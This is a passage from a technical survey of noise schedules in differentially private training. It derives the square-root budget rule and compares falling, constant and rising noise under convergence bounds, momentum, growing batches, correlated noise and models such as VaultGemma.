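The weight w_t is therefore proportional to γ^(T−t). In the example bowl γ = 0.9, so noise added ten steps before the end counts 35% as much as noise in the last step, and noise added fifty steps before the end counts 0.5% as much. In a 100-step run, a unit of variance in the second half does 194 times as much damage as a unit in the first. The falling schedule from the worked example needed a ratio of only 2.1, and the ratio is above that whenever γ is below about 0.985.

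For the squared-distance loss, every inequality in this proof is an equality. There M = m = 1, and a learning rate of 0.1 gives γ = 0.81. (The earlier calculation for that problem used 0.9 because it followed distances, and the loss is proportional to the distance squared.) In the example bowl, the proof is much looser. A learning rate of 1 removes all earlier noise along the steep direction in a single step, and noise along the shallow direction adds little to the loss. The exact weights, next to those in the bound, are:

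| Step | Weight in the bound | Exact weight |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 1 | 0.55 |
| One before the last | 0.9 | 0.041 |
| Ten before the last | 0.35 | 0.006 |

The bound overstates the damage from noise at every step, and most of all at early steps. It correctly predicts that later noise does more damage, but not how steeply the damage rises. Momentum and general non-convex losses change the weights and can reverse this trend. Each weight also contains the square of the learning rate, so a learning rate that falls during training already reduces the damage from late noise.

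The three assumptions cannot all hold everywhere. Under the PL condition the loss grows at least quadratically with distance from the minimisers, but a gradient no longer than G allows only linear growth. Menart and colleagues note this conflict, assume the condition only in a region around the starting point, and prove that their algorithms stay inside it. Hong and colleagues do not prove that their algorithm stays in such a region. Gaussian noise can push a model arbitrarily far, so their theorem applies only to runs that stay where all three assumptions hold. Clipping does not solve this, because a clipped gradient can be too short to bring the model back at the rate the proof requires.

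### The best division of the budget

The designer can now choose the σ_t that minimise Σ w_tσ_t² while keeping the total privacy charge ρ = Σ 1/(2σ_t²) fixed. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, applied to the sequences 1/σ_t and √w_t·σ_t, gives

(Σ 1/σ_t²)(Σ w_tσ_t²) ≥ (Σ √w_t)²

The first factor is 2ρ, so no schedule can bring the weighted noise below (Σ √w_t)²/(2ρ). Equality holds only when 1/σ_t² is proportional to w_tσ_t², which means

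σ_t² ∝ 1/√w_t and ρ_t ∝ √w_t

A uniform schedule has σ_t² = T/(2ρ), which gives a total weighted noise of T Σ w_t/(2ρ). This exceeds the optimal schedule's total by T²/(2ρ) times the variance of √w_t across the steps, so the possible gain from varying the noise depends on how much the weights differ.

The optimal budget for a step is proportional to the square root of w_t because extra budget has diminishing returns. The noise variance of a step is 1/(2ρ_t), so its damage is w_t/(2ρ_t), and a little extra budget reduces that damage by an amount proportional to w_t/ρ_t². At the optimum this reduction must be the same for every step, since otherwise moving budget between two steps would help. A step whose noise does four times as much damage per unit of variance therefore gets twice the budget.

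With geometric weights, the best noise variance is multiplied by √γ at every step, so on a logarithmic scale it falls at half the rate at which the weights grow. For γ = 0.9, it falls by about 5% per step. In the 100-step example, the best noise multiplier falls from 95 to 7.0, compared with 16.0 throughout the uniform schedule. Only the last 32 steps have less noise than that. The last 20 steps use 65% of the privacy budget, and the first 50 use 7%.

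This optimum minimises an upper bound on the loss, so it may not minimise the loss itself. Biccari and Song therefore optimise the tracking error directly, by simulating the training dynamics. When those dynamics are linear, they obtain a square-root rule for the tracking error itself. They also prove, without the PL condition, that every optimal schedule uses the whole budget, because lowering the noise of the final step always reduces the tracking error. They caution that a small tracking error is only a proxy for good predictions.

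For sampled batches, Hong and colleagues adopted Yu and colleagues' planning price of p²/σ_t² per step. It has the same form as the full-batch price, so they reached the same square-root rule. As the accounting showed, it holds only when the noise is high. With the central-limit price, e^(1/σ_t²) − 1, minimising the same sum gives

e^(1/σ_t²)/σ_t⁴ ∝ w_t

At high noise the exponential is close to 1 and the schedule reduces to the square-root rule. At low noise the exponential offsets most of the growth in the weights, so the noise should fall less steeply. For example, with γ = 0.9, 100 steps and a last noise multiplier of 0.614 (the value used in VaultGemma), the square-root rule would give the first step 184 times the variance of the last. The corrected rule gives it about 50 times.

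### Run length decides the gain

The gain from the best schedule depends on how long the run is compared with 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps over which noise still matters. For γ = 0.9 this is 10 steps. In the table, a value of 1 is the damage from a single step that uses the whole budget:

| Steps T | Noise term, uniform | Noise term, best schedule | Best ÷ uniform | First-step variance ÷ last-step variance |
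|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65 | 64 | 98% | 1.6 |
| 50 | 497 | 327 | 66% | 13 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 376 | 38% | 184 |

In a 10-step run, all the noise still matters at the end, so the steps should get nearly equal budgets. In a 100-step run, a uniform schedule uses 90% of the budget on steps whose noise has mostly disappeared by the end, and its noise term grows in proportion to T. The best schedule's noise term levels off at (1 − √γ)⁻², which is 380 here. For long runs, the ratio of the best schedule's noise term to the uniform schedule's is about 4/(T(1 − γ)), so the best schedule reduces the noise term substantially once the run is several times longer than 4/(1 − γ) steps.

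Simpler schedules capture part of this gain. The two-level schedule from the worked example, with σ = 20 and then 13.7, reduces the noise term to 74% of its value under uniform noise. *Balancing Utility and Privacy* (2025) uses a variance proportional to 1/k at step k. Its privacy theorem requires the starting variance to grow with the square of the number of steps, while the variance of a uniform schedule only needs to grow in proportion to the number of steps. With full batches and 100 steps, the variance is about 50 times the uniform value at the first step and half of it at the last. For γ = 0.9, the noise term is 56% of its value under uniform noise.

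Comparing schedules at the same T flatters the unequal one. A designer with a uniform schedule would not run for 100 steps if the noise term kept growing while γ^T had already become negligible. Let a be the damage from one step that uses the whole budget, as a fraction of the starting excess loss: a = dG²/(4ρMN²E_0). For a = 10⁻⁴ and γ = 0.9, the full bound, including γ^T, is as follows:

| Steps T | Uniform | Best schedule | Best ÷ uniform |
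|---|---|---|---|
| 44 (best for uniform) | 0.053 | 0.041 | 76% |
| 63 (best for the schedule) | 0.064 | 0.037 | 57% |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.038 | 38% |

With the best T for each schedule, the bound is 0.053 for uniform noise and 0.037 for the unequal schedule, a reduction of 31%. At T = 100 the reduction appears to be 62%, but half of that comes from running the uniform schedule for too long. In the table, the unequal schedule's bound barely changes between 63 and 100 steps, while the uniform bound rises by more than half. A poor choice of T therefore raises the bound less with the unequal schedule, which helps when tuning T would use more of the privacy budget.

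### A factor of ln N

The main theoretical result of Hong and colleagues compares the two schedules with T optimised for each. For fixed curvature and a large number of records N, the bounds on the excess loss grow as

uniform: d ln N/(N²ρ)

best schedule: d/(N²ρ)

The uniform bound contains a logarithm because bringing γ^T down to the size of the noise takes a number of steps T proportional to ln N, and a uniform schedule multiplies the noise by T. Under the best schedule, the noise term levels off as T grows, so the extra steps add almost nothing to it.

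Hong and colleagues attribute the earlier, looser bound for uniform noise under the PL condition, which contained ln² N, to *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization Revisited* (Wang, Ye and Xu, 2018). That analysis in effect gave the noise of every step a weight of 1. Putting the weights γ^(T−t) into the proof removes one logarithm without changing the algorithm. Varying the noise removes only the other one, so comparing the schedule with the older bound would overstate its benefit by one logarithm.

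The size of the effect can be read off the bound for γ = 0.9. Since a is proportional to 1/N², each row below has ten times as many records as the one above:

| a | Best uniform run | Best scheduled run | Uniform ÷ schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.79 (4 steps) | 0.79 (4 steps) | 1.0 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.053 (44 steps) | 0.037 (63 steps) | 1.5 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁴ (88 steps) | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ (150 steps) | 2.6 |
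| 10⁻⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ (132 steps) | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ (237 steps) | 3.7 |

Each tenfold increase in the data eventually adds about 1.15 to the ratio. In the top row the noise is so strong that the best run stops after four steps, and the schedule gains nothing. A smaller privacy budget has the same effect on *a* as fewer records.

These figures use the exact minimum of the bound. Hong and colleagues approximated the best uniform T because the equation for it has no simple solution. For a = 10⁻⁴, their formula gives 66 steps and a bound of 0.067, while the exact minimum is 0.053 at 44 steps. The approximation does not affect the ln N result, which concerns the rate of growth, but it would exaggerate the schedule's advantage in a numerical comparison.

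The bounds above apply to the loss on the training records. To extend them to new data, Hong and colleagues add a term, G²T/(MN), that bounds how much better the model can do on its training records than on others, but they drop it when comparing schedules. The term shrinks only as T/N, while the privacy error shrinks roughly as 1/N², so it exceeds the privacy error once N is large compared with d/ρ. It also grows with T, and the best scheduled runs are longer. The bound for new data therefore improves by ln N only while privacy noise is the main source of error, but the ratio in the table is largest when N is large.

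### What no private algorithm can beat

Both results are upper bounds, so a smaller bound for one schedule does not prove that the other performs worse. Lower bounds show how much the upper bounds could still be improved. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2014) obtained lower bounds for convex losses from a simple problem: the loss is minus the inner product of the parameters with a data point, so minimising it means finding the direction of the data's mean. An algorithm that minimised this loss too accurately would reveal the mean more precisely than differential privacy allows.

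For strongly convex losses, Wang and colleagues quote a lower bound proportional to d/(N²ε²). Menart and colleagues extended such results to the PL condition, showing that for any algorithm with a total privacy budget of ρ, there is a dataset and a smooth PL loss for which the excess loss is at least of order d/(N²ρ), up to logarithmic factors. Strongly convex losses are a special case of PL losses, and allowing non-convex PL losses does not make the best possible rate worse.

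The best schedule's bound therefore matches the known limit in its dependence on N, d and ρ, and the uniform bound is a logarithm above it. Two qualifications reduce the importance of that logarithm:

- The lower bound of Menart and colleagues hides logarithmic factors, and Wang and colleagues leave factors of ln(1/δ) out of their comparison. Designers usually choose δ well below 1/N, so ln(1/δ) is larger than ln N.
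- Both schedules' upper bounds exceed the lower bound by a further factor of the condition number κ, which is 10 in the example bowl. Varying the noise does not remove it. At a = 10⁻⁴ the schedule improves the bound by a factor of 1.5.

Methods other than unequal noise can also reach the optimal rate. Wang and colleagues list two older methods for strongly convex losses whose bounds have no ln N. Output perturbation adds noise only to the finished model, and objective perturbation adds a random term to the loss before training. Neither has a noise schedule, but Wang and colleagues' version of output perturbation does not cover regularisers with corners, and objective perturbation needs the exact minimum. Hong and colleagues cite a method by Feldman, Koren and Talwar that reaches a similar rate on new data by changing the batch size, but they prefer to vary the noise because the designer cannot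 control batch sizes in some systems, such as federated learning.

Absolute noise can fall without making privacy losses unequal, as in one of Menart and colleagues' algorithms. It measures the full gradient once at the start of each round and afterwards measures only the change in the gradient from one step to the next. As the loss falls, the steps get shorter and the gradient changes less between them, so the sensitivity of the change also falls. Under the PL condition, the absolute noise on these changes shrinks from round to round in proportion to their sensitivity, so the noise multiplier stays the same. The resulting bound is optimal up to logarithmic factors and still includes the number of rounds, which grows with ln N.

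### Federated learning with local privacy

The same argument also applies to federated learning, in which workers train a shared model through a central server without sharing their records. *Dynamic Privacy Allocation for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning with Composite Objectives* (Zhang, Fay and Johansson, 2023) uses it for local differential privacy, in which each worker adds noise to its own update before sending it. This protects the workers from the server as well as from outsiders.

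Zhang and colleagues minimise a composite objective, the sum of a smooth, strongly convex loss and a regulariser that may have corners, such as a weighted sum of absolute values that pushes small parameters to zero. After each exchange with the server, a worker applies a proximal step, which pulls its model towards values that make the regulariser smaller. They require the output of this step to stay within a bounded region, which gives each example's gradient a maximum length B without clipping.

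The proof follows a quantity Φ, the squared distance of the workers' models from the optimum plus a term for how far the corrections that keep the workers in agreement are from their ideal values. With learning rate η, n workers, d parameters and absolute noise ξ_t, they show that

Φ_{t+1} ≤ (1 − η·min{m, 1}) Φ_t + (5/2)ndη²ξ_t²

on average. This has the same form as the PL inequality, with 1 − η·min{m, 1} in place of γ, so Cauchy-Schwarz gives the same solution, a variance that falls geometrically. With s records per worker, the noise part of the final bound is

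20B²d / (ρ n s² min{m², 1})

It contains no T. Under a uniform schedule, the noise part grows in proportion to T.

Zhang and colleagues compare this theorem's error bound with those of three earlier federated algorithms that use constant noise. The earlier bounds depend on ε, δ, d, n and s in the same way, but only if the designer picks the right number of rounds, T. The theorem therefore removes the need to tune T but does not improve the rate.

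The schedule gets this stability by making the early steps so noisy that they are almost useless. With a contraction factor of 0.9 and 1,000 steps, the first step has about 7 × 10²² times the noise variance of the last. Running for longer therefore mostly adds steps that barely affect the final model. This works only if the model contracts back towards the optimum from any distance. Strong convexity and the bounded proximal step guarantee this in Zhang and colleagues' setting. Neural networks with clipped gradients have no such guarantee, so a designer would need to cap the early noise.

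Their main experiment trained a regularised logistic regression on a standard benchmark dataset, with 20 workers, 100 records each, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴. They tried run lengths from 1,000 to 8,000 rounds and averaged 20 runs at each. With more rounds, the three earlier algorithms improved and then got worse, while the new algorithm's error fell and then stayed flat. The new algorithm also reached a lower error than the best of the three. On a second dataset, with a non-smooth regulariser, it improved up to 3,000 rounds and changed little between 3,000 and 5,000. The flat curves agree with the theorem. The lower error is weaker evidence for unequal noise, because the algorithms differ in more than their schedules and the comparison did not include the new algorithm with constant noise.

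*ADP-VRSGP* (2025) applies a related idea to workers that exchange models without a server. It lowers the noise in stages, adapts the learning rate along with it, and averages past gradients to reduce the variance. Its tighter bound on the error from noise therefore reflects all three changes, and the learning rate alone can alter the weights that the argument for lowering noise depends on.

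## When the proofs favour constant or rising noise

Hong and colleagues' noise schedule falls because, in their setting, every update shrinks the noise already in the model and only the final model's loss counts. If either condition is missing, the best schedule can be constant or rising. Designers can also make the end of a run less noisy without lowering the noise multiplier.

### Where the noise goes after it enters

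Biccari and Song derived a rule that covers falling, flat and rising schedules. Let δ_t be the gap at step t between the noisy model and the model that the same run would have reached without noise. While the gap is small, each update multiplies it by a matrix A_t = I − η_tH_t and adds fresh noise:

δ_{t+1} = A_tδ_t − η_tΔ_tσ_tξ_t

I is the identity matrix, H_t holds the second derivatives of the loss (its curvature), Δ_t is the sensitivity and ξ_t is a standard Gaussian vector. The noise from step t reaches the final model multiplied by every later matrix. Write P_t for the product of those matrices. The noise vectors are independent, so their squared effects add. With σ_t² = 1/(2ρ_t), the tracking error is

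Σ a_t/ρ_t, where a_t = ½η_t²Δ_t²‖P_t‖²

and ‖P_t‖² is the sum of the squared entries of P_t. Since a_t is half the influence weight w_t, the Cauchy-Schwarz argument applies as before, and the best charges are

ρ_t = ρ√a_t / Σ√a_s

A step should get more of the budget if its learning rate or sensitivity is large, or if later updates preserve its noise. Biccari and Song stress that the rule has no built-in preference for early or late steps. For a model with one parameter and a constant learning rate, the curvature alone decides the direction. Over 100 steps:

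| Factor per update | Shape of the loss | Charge of first step ÷ charge of last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Curves upwards | 0.37 |
| 1.00 | Flat | 1 |
| 1.01 | Curves downwards, as near a saddle point | 2.7 |

In the last row, each update amplifies the noise from earlier steps, so the early steps need more accurate gradients than the later ones. The formula is least reliable in this case, because the gap grows and soon violates the assumption that it is small.

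The tracking error also counts movements that do not affect the loss. Suppose that updates shrink the noise in one parameter by 10% per step, and that nine other parameters have no effect on the loss and keep all their noise. The best schedule for the tracking error gives the last step only 5% more budget than the first, while the best schedule for the loss gives each step 11% more than the one before. Biccari and Song's formula can include a matrix that weights each direction by its importance, but the designer has to know those weights before training.

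If later updates leave the noise unchanged, P_t is the identity matrix at every step and a_t depends only on the learning rate and the sensitivity. The sensitivity is proportional to C_t/b_t, so

ρ_t ∝ η_tC_t/b_t

With a constant clipping norm and batch size, the best charge is proportional to the learning rate, so σ_t is proportional to 1/√η_t. When the learning rate falls to a quarter of its value, the noise multiplier should double. The noise that reaches the model, η_tσ_t, then falls to a half, whereas with a constant σ_t it would fall to a quarter. This rule did as well as full optimisation in Biccari and Song's own test with a learning rate that jumps during the run.

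### Judging the whole run instead of the last model

Few neural networks provably satisfy the PL condition. Without it, a standard proof bounds the size of the gradient instead of the loss. Du and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for smooth losses that need not be convex. Leaving clipping bias aside, and with s_t for the absolute noise and g_t for the clipped batch gradient, smoothness gives, on average over the noise and the sampling,

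L(θ_{t+1}) ≤ L(θ_t) − η‖∇L(θ_t)‖² + (Mη²/2)(‖g_t‖² + d·s_t²)

Adding this up over T steps cancels all the losses except the first and the last. Rearranging gives

average of ‖∇L(θ_t)‖² ≤ (L(θ_1) − L(θ_{T+1}))/(ηT) + (Mη/2T) Σ(‖g_t‖² + d·s_t²)

Every s_t² has the same coefficient here. Under the PL condition, noise that raised the loss also guaranteed a larger gradient, which pulled the model back faster. Without that guarantee, each step's noise counts in full, so the best schedule is uniform when the clipping norm is constant. If C_t varies, the weight of σ_t² becomes C_t², and the square-root rule gives ρ_t ∝ C_t and σ_t ∝ 1/√C_t.

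Du and colleagues recommend lowering the noise multiplier along with the clipping norm, but under their theorem the best multiplier rises as C_t falls. They consider the theorem's assumptions too simple for neural networks and prefer to choose the schedule by measured performance. One of their refinements lets the smoothness constant M_t differ between steps. The weight on step t is then M_tC_t², so the step's best share of the privacy budget is proportional to C_t√M_t, but nobody knows M_t before training.

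The best schedule depends as much on the quantity being minimised as on the shape of the loss. A bound on the average gradient describes a model picked at random from the steps of the run, while most trainers publish the last one. Suppose we use the recursion from the PL proof, with γ = 0.9 and 100 steps, to minimise the average excess loss over the run instead of the final excess loss. Noise from step t then harms every later model, so its weight is 1 + γ + … + γ^(T−t), which is almost 10 for early steps and 1 for the last. The best schedule gives the last step about a third of the privacy budget of an early one, so the noise multiplier rises by nearly 80%, almost all of it in the last 30 steps. For the same updates, minimising only the final excess loss requires a multiplier that falls throughout.

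### Noise matched to the learning rate

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, studied the same kind of non-convex bound with a learning rate that changes during training. The part of their bound that comes from privacy noise is proportional to

(Σ η_t²σ_t²)(Σ 1/σ_t²) / Σ η_t

For a given sequence of learning rates, this is smallest when σ_t² is proportional to 1/η_t, the same rule that Biccari and Song's model gives when nothing shrinks the noise. Constant noise is therefore optimal when the learning rate is constant. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the result conflicts with the intuition, which they trace to Lee and Kifer, that a model near its optimum needs more accurate gradients.

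The best noise schedule cuts the noise term by a factor of T Σ η_t² / (Σ η_t)² compared with constant noise. For a learning rate of 1/√(20 + t), which Wu and colleagues used in some experiments, this factor is 1.7 in a run of 11,760 steps and 2.0 in one of 39,200 steps. For a learning rate that falls linearly to zero, it is 4/3 at any length. Constant noise with a falling learning rate is therefore close to the best schedule under this bound.

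Some optimisers, such as AdaGrad, set the learning rate from the gradients seen so far. Noise matched to such a learning rate would depend on the private data, but Wu and colleagues' privacy theorem requires a noise sequence fixed in advance. They therefore choose the noise to match a guessed learning rate that falls roughly as 1/√t, with a constant that the designer must tune.

Their experiments used a small image network, pretrained on the CIFAR-100 images and then trained privately on CIFAR-10. In one set the learning rate fell from 0.1 almost to zero, and they tried three clipping norms and three run lengths (60, 120 and 200 epochs) at each of five privacy budgets. The table compares each method at its own best setting, and then gives the largest gap between the methods at any one shared setting. The accuracies are averages of five runs, and the ε values are Wu and colleagues' estimates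 for 60 epochs with C = 1:

| ε | Best accuracy, constant noise | Best accuracy, matched noise | Gap at best settings | Largest gap at one setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 56.1% | 57.1% | 0.9 | 15.4 |
| 0.43 | 59.7% | 59.8% | 0.1 | 14.5 |
| 0.57 | 61.5% | 62.2% | 0.6 | 13.8 |
| 1.23 | 66.2% | 66.4% | 0.2 | 9.3 |
| 3.24 | 69.4% | 69.9% | 0.5 | 3.0 |

The large gaps come from long runs and high clipping norms, where both methods did worse than at their best settings. At the four stricter budgets, the gap between the two methods at their best settings is no more than about one and a half standard deviations of the five runs. Wu and colleagues attribute the wider gaps in longer runs to a factor of ln T in their bound, but for the learning rate used here the factor is 1.5 whatever the run length, so ln T cannot be the reason. Matched noise mainly reduced the harm from a poor choice of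 run length or clipping norm, which is useful when tuning would itself use up privacy budget.

### Momentum

Most optimisers for neural networks use momentum, which means they move the model against a running average of past gradients instead of just the latest one. In Hong and colleagues' version, the average at step t gives the gradient from step i a weight of (1−β)β^(t−i)/(1−β^t), where β is usually about 0.9. The divisor 1−β^t makes the weights sum to 1 even when the average contains only a few gradients.

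That correction makes early noise more harmful because the first gradient makes up all of the first average and a large part of the next few. With β = 0.9 on a flat loss, noise in the first gradient moves the model about three times as far as the same noise in the middle of the run. If there are too few later updates to remove this noise, the first gradients should have the least noise.

Under the PL condition, Hong and colleagues prove that the best noise schedule with momentum depends on whether the run is longer than a threshold, the largest t for which γ^(t−1) is at least (1−β)/(1−β^t). In shorter runs, the influence weights fall over time and the best noise variance rises. In longer runs, the weights rise and the best variance falls, as it does without momentum. For β = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 230 steps. In a 100-step run, the best variance rises by about 0.5% per step, so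 the last step has 1.6 times the variance of the first. In runs below the threshold, the bound for uniform noise has no factor of ln N that varying the noise could remove. Hong and colleagues conclude that varying the noise matters less with momentum than without it.

The theorem's simplified weights miss an effect at the end of the run. A gradient enters the average with weight 1−β and has the rest of its influence over later steps, so noise in the last few gradients never takes full effect. In a one-parameter model with β = 0.9 and a learning rate times curvature of 0.01, noise from the final step moves the final model only 10% as far as it would without momentum. Noise added 25 steps earlier does the most harm, moving the final model 84% of that same no-momentum distance. By the square-root rule, the final step should therefore have 8.4 times the noise variance of that earlier step. In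 a long run, the best noise level would fall for most of training and then rise over the last 25 steps.

### Growing batches

The absolute noise is s_t = σ_tC/b_t, so a designer can also reduce it by enlarging the batch. A larger batch uses each record more often, which increases the privacy loss. At high noise, a sampled step adds a privacy loss of about p²/σ_t², where p = b_t/N. This equals C²/(N²s_t²), which does not depend on the batch size once s_t is fixed. Reaching a given s_t therefore adds about the same privacy loss whether the designer enlarges the batch or lowers the multiplier.

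*Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (2020) contains a related equivalence. One step can replace k ordinary steps if the batch and learning rate are k times as large and the noise multiplier is √k times as large. The total noise added to the model has the same variance, the privacy loss is about the same, and the learning curve should change little.

At low noise a larger batch does save budget, because it avoids the exponential price of small multipliers. A step with σ = 0.5 costs 53.6p² under the central-limit formula. The designer can get the same absolute noise from larger batches:

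| Batch size | σ | Price of the step |
|---|---|---|
| b | 0.5 | 53.6p² |
| 2b | 1 | 6.9p² |
| 4b | 2 | 4.5p² |

The penalty does not fall below 4p², however large the batch. Doubling the batch achieves most of the possible reduction but requires computing twice as many gradients.

In *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Feldman, Koren and Talwar (2020) propose Snowball-SGD, which passes through the data once with a batch size at step t proportional to 1/√(T−t+1). The absolute noise is constant, but the sensitivity shrinks as the batches grow, so the noise multiplier rises tenfold over a run of 100 steps.

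The multipliers differ because later noise does not protect all records equally. Feldman and colleagues count the privacy loss of the final model only and use amplification by iteration, so the noise of every later step also hides a record from an early step. A record in the last batch is hidden only by the last step's noise. Increasing the batch size over the run reduces the influence of each late record by exactly enough to give every record the same guarantee. With equal batches, the trainer would have to set the noise of the whole run high enough to protect the last batch.

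Snowball-SGD needs only as many gradient computations as there are records. Its error on new data matches the best possible rate up to a factor of ln N, and a second version, with a learning rate that falls towards the end, removes the ln N. The method has several costs:

- The proof requires convex losses with limited curvature.
- The guarantee covers only the last model. Feldman and colleagues show that the average of all the models in the run can be far less private.
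- The last quarter of the steps uses about half of the data, so the trainer needs control over batch sizes and enough memory for the largest batch.

### Falling learning rates

Training schedules usually lower the learning rate towards the end, for reasons unrelated to privacy. The lower rate already reduces the damage from late noise, and it does not weaken the privacy guarantee because the trainer applies it after adding the noise.

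In the squared-distance problem, a falling learning rate can replace unequal noise completely. Let m be the mean of the data and n_t the noise at step t, and set the learning rate to 1/t. Each update is then

θ_{t+1} = (1 − 1/t)θ_t + (1/t)(m − n_t)

After T steps the model equals m minus the plain average of all the noise vectors. Every step has the same influence weight, so uniform noise is exactly optimal. The next table compares this run with a constant learning rate of 0.1 over 100 full-batch steps. The unit is the noise variance from a single release that uses the whole budget:

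| Learning rate | Noise multiplier | Noise variance in the final model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Constant | 5.3 |
| 0.1 | Best falling schedule | 1.0 |
| 1/t | Constant | 1.0 |
| 1/t | Falling schedule designed for 0.1 | 339 |

Either change alone removes all the avoidable noise. Making both without recalculating the schedule performs very badly, because the second relies on early noise dying out, and the 1/t learning rate preserves it.

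A decaying learning rate is a less effective substitute for unequal noise when the loss curves differently in different directions. In the example bowl, a learning rate of 1/t suits the steep direction but leaves 59% of the starting distance in the shallow direction after 100 steps, while a constant learning rate of 1 leaves less than 0.01%. If all parameters share one learning rate, lowering it to reduce the effect of late noise also slows progress, whereas varying the noise across steps does not change the speed of descent.

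Another algorithm by Feldman and colleagues combines a constant multiplier with falling absolute noise. It splits the data between a series of phases. Each phase runs SGD without noise on its own share of the records, then adds Gaussian noise once to the resulting model. For smooth convex losses with gradient norms of at most G, replacing one record moves that model by at most 2ηG, where η is the learning rate. Later phases search only a smaller region around the previous answer, so they can use smaller learning rates, which reduce both the sensitivity and the absolute noise. No record appears in more than one phase, so the privacy losses of the phases do not add up. However, the algorithm uses each record only once, and its proof again requires convexity.

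### Noise that cancels itself

In ordinary DP-SGD the noise at each step is independent of the noise at every other step. Matrix factorisation correlates it, so that later noise cancels part of the earlier noise. Let each row of a matrix g hold the gradient of one step. A triangular matrix A of learning rates turns g into the total movement of the model after each step. The trainer splits A into a product RS, adds Gaussian noise Z to Sg, and multiplies the result by R:

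R(Sg + Z) = A(g + S⁻¹Z)

The right-hand side is ordinary gradient descent with noise S⁻¹Z instead of Z. One gradient now affects several rows of Sg, so the trainer has to scale up Z by the length of the longest column of S.

As an example, let the noise at step t be z_t − 0.9z_{t−1}, where the z_t are independent. The longest column of S then has length 2.29, so each z_t needs 5.3 times the variance that independent noise would need. If each record appears in only one of 100 steps, the learning rate is constant, and independent noise has variance 1 per step, the results are:

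| Noise variance | Independent noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|
| In a single gradient | 1 | 9.5 |
| In the sum of 100 gradients | 100 | 10.5 |
| In the final model, if each update shrinks old noise by 10% | 5.3 | 5.3 |

On a flat loss, correlation removes about 90% of the accumulated noise. On the bowl-shaped loss in the last row, the updates already remove old noise as fast as correlation would cancel it, so correlation doesn't help. In both cases, correlation makes each individual gradient much noisier.

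*Learning Rate Scheduling with Matrix Factorization for Private Training* (Kalinin and Andersson, Foundations of Responsible Computing 2026) extends the theory to learning rates that fall during training. When the learning rate decays exponentially to a fixed fraction of its starting value, the largest noise standard deviation over a run of n steps grows as √n if the noise is independent, but only as ln n with a factorisation that takes the decay into account. Kalinin and Andersson proved that no factorisation can improve on the ln n rate. The theory assumes that the noise does not change the gradients.

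Kalinin and Andersson tested the methods on CIFAR-10 with ε = 9, a small convolutional network, 10 epochs and batches of 128. DP-SGD needed a noise multiplier of 0.479 whether the learning rate was constant or fell to an eighth of its starting value. The correlated methods needed multipliers between 1.9 and 3.2. A falling learning rate improved the accuracy of every method, including DP-SGD. Fitting the factorisation to the learning rate improved accuracy further for one family of methods but not reliably for the others. Their explanation is that the fitted versions put more noise into each step, and a network does not respond linearly to noise that large. They did not test DP-SGD with unequal multipliers, so the experiment does not show whether correlated or unequal noise works better.

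Correlated noise also restricts how the trainer runs the job. In one version Kalinin and Andersson tested, each step's noise draws on the last 64 noise vectors, each as large as the model. When the trainer reuses records, the analysis requires a minimum number of steps between uses of the same record.

*Better Batches, Better Privacy* (2026) tested how well the theoretical noise error predicts results on a language model by fine-tuning a two-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on medical abstracts for 512 steps, with ε between 1 and 16. Across five combinations of batch selection and noise correlation, the training loss was almost linear in the theoretical error (R² = 0.995). This close relationship required a version of the AdamW optimiser that smooths the noisy gradients. With standard Adam, the loss tracked the theoretical error less closely, which is consistent with Kalinin and Andersson's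 concern about noise in individual steps. At a fixed correlation, the best batch selection rule matched the loss of an established one with 9% to 39% less privacy budget.

### What VaultGemma used

The *VaultGemma* team kept the multiplier constant and lowered the absolute noise with very large batches. They shortened the training sequences partly to make room for those batches, and ran on 2,048 chips, summing gradients from 64 passes for every update. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) describes very large batches as essential to useful private language models, and cites a batch of about 283,000 even for BertTiny, a much smaller model.

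To plan the run, the VaultGemma team fitted a formula that predicts the final loss from the model's size, the number of steps and the ratio of noise to batch size. For each combination of size and ratio, they trained with seven learning rates. The prediction came within 1% of the full run's loss. The formula covers only runs with a single ratio of noise to batch size, so the team compared only constant-noise runs. Their choice is therefore not evidence that constant noise works better than a varying multiplier. One run also does not establish what other developers do. Kalinin and Andersson note that Google reported using matrix factorisation to train language models for phones and other devices in 2024.

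VaultGemma's low noise multiplier does mean that reducing the noise late in training would use much more of the privacy budget. Halving a step's absolute noise by lowering σ from 0.614 to 0.307 would multiply the privacy budget that step uses by about 3,000 under the central-limit formula, which is only a rough guide at such low noise. Doubling the batch would also halve the noise, using four times the privacy budget and twice the computation, but the computing budget had already limited VaultGemma's batch size.

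## Training experiments with schedules fixed in advance

The best schedule depends on how fast training erases the effect of earlier noise, and nobody knows that rate for a neural network before the run starts. Most experimenters have therefore guessed a simple curve for σ_t in advance, nearly always a falling one, and compared it with constant noise under the same privacy budget.

Such a comparison isolates the effect of unequal noise only if the two runs are otherwise identical. Changing the clipping rule, shortening the run, switching accountants or tuning one run more than the other can raise accuracy regardless of the schedule. Most of the published gains involve at least one of these changes.

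### Four decay curves

Yu and colleagues borrowed four curves from the schedules that engineers use to lower the learning rate. Here t is the epoch number, starting from 0, and σ₀ is the multiplier in the first epoch:

| Family | Noise multiplier in epoch t | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Time-based | σ₀/(1 + kt) | Falls almost in a straight line at first, and roughly as 1/t once t is well past 1/k |
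| Exponential | σ₀e^(−kt) | Shrinks by the same percentage every epoch |
| Step | σ₀k^⌊t/P⌋ | Stays constant for P epochs, then drops by the factor k |
| Polynomial | (σ₀ − σ_end)(1 − t/P)^k + σ_end | Reaches σ_end after P epochs, in a straight line if k = 1 |

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. Yu and colleagues shuffled their data, so each epoch costs 1/(2σ_t²).

The exponential curve has the strongest theoretical support, because it is optimal, with k = ¼ ln(1/γ) per step, when the influence weights are geometric.

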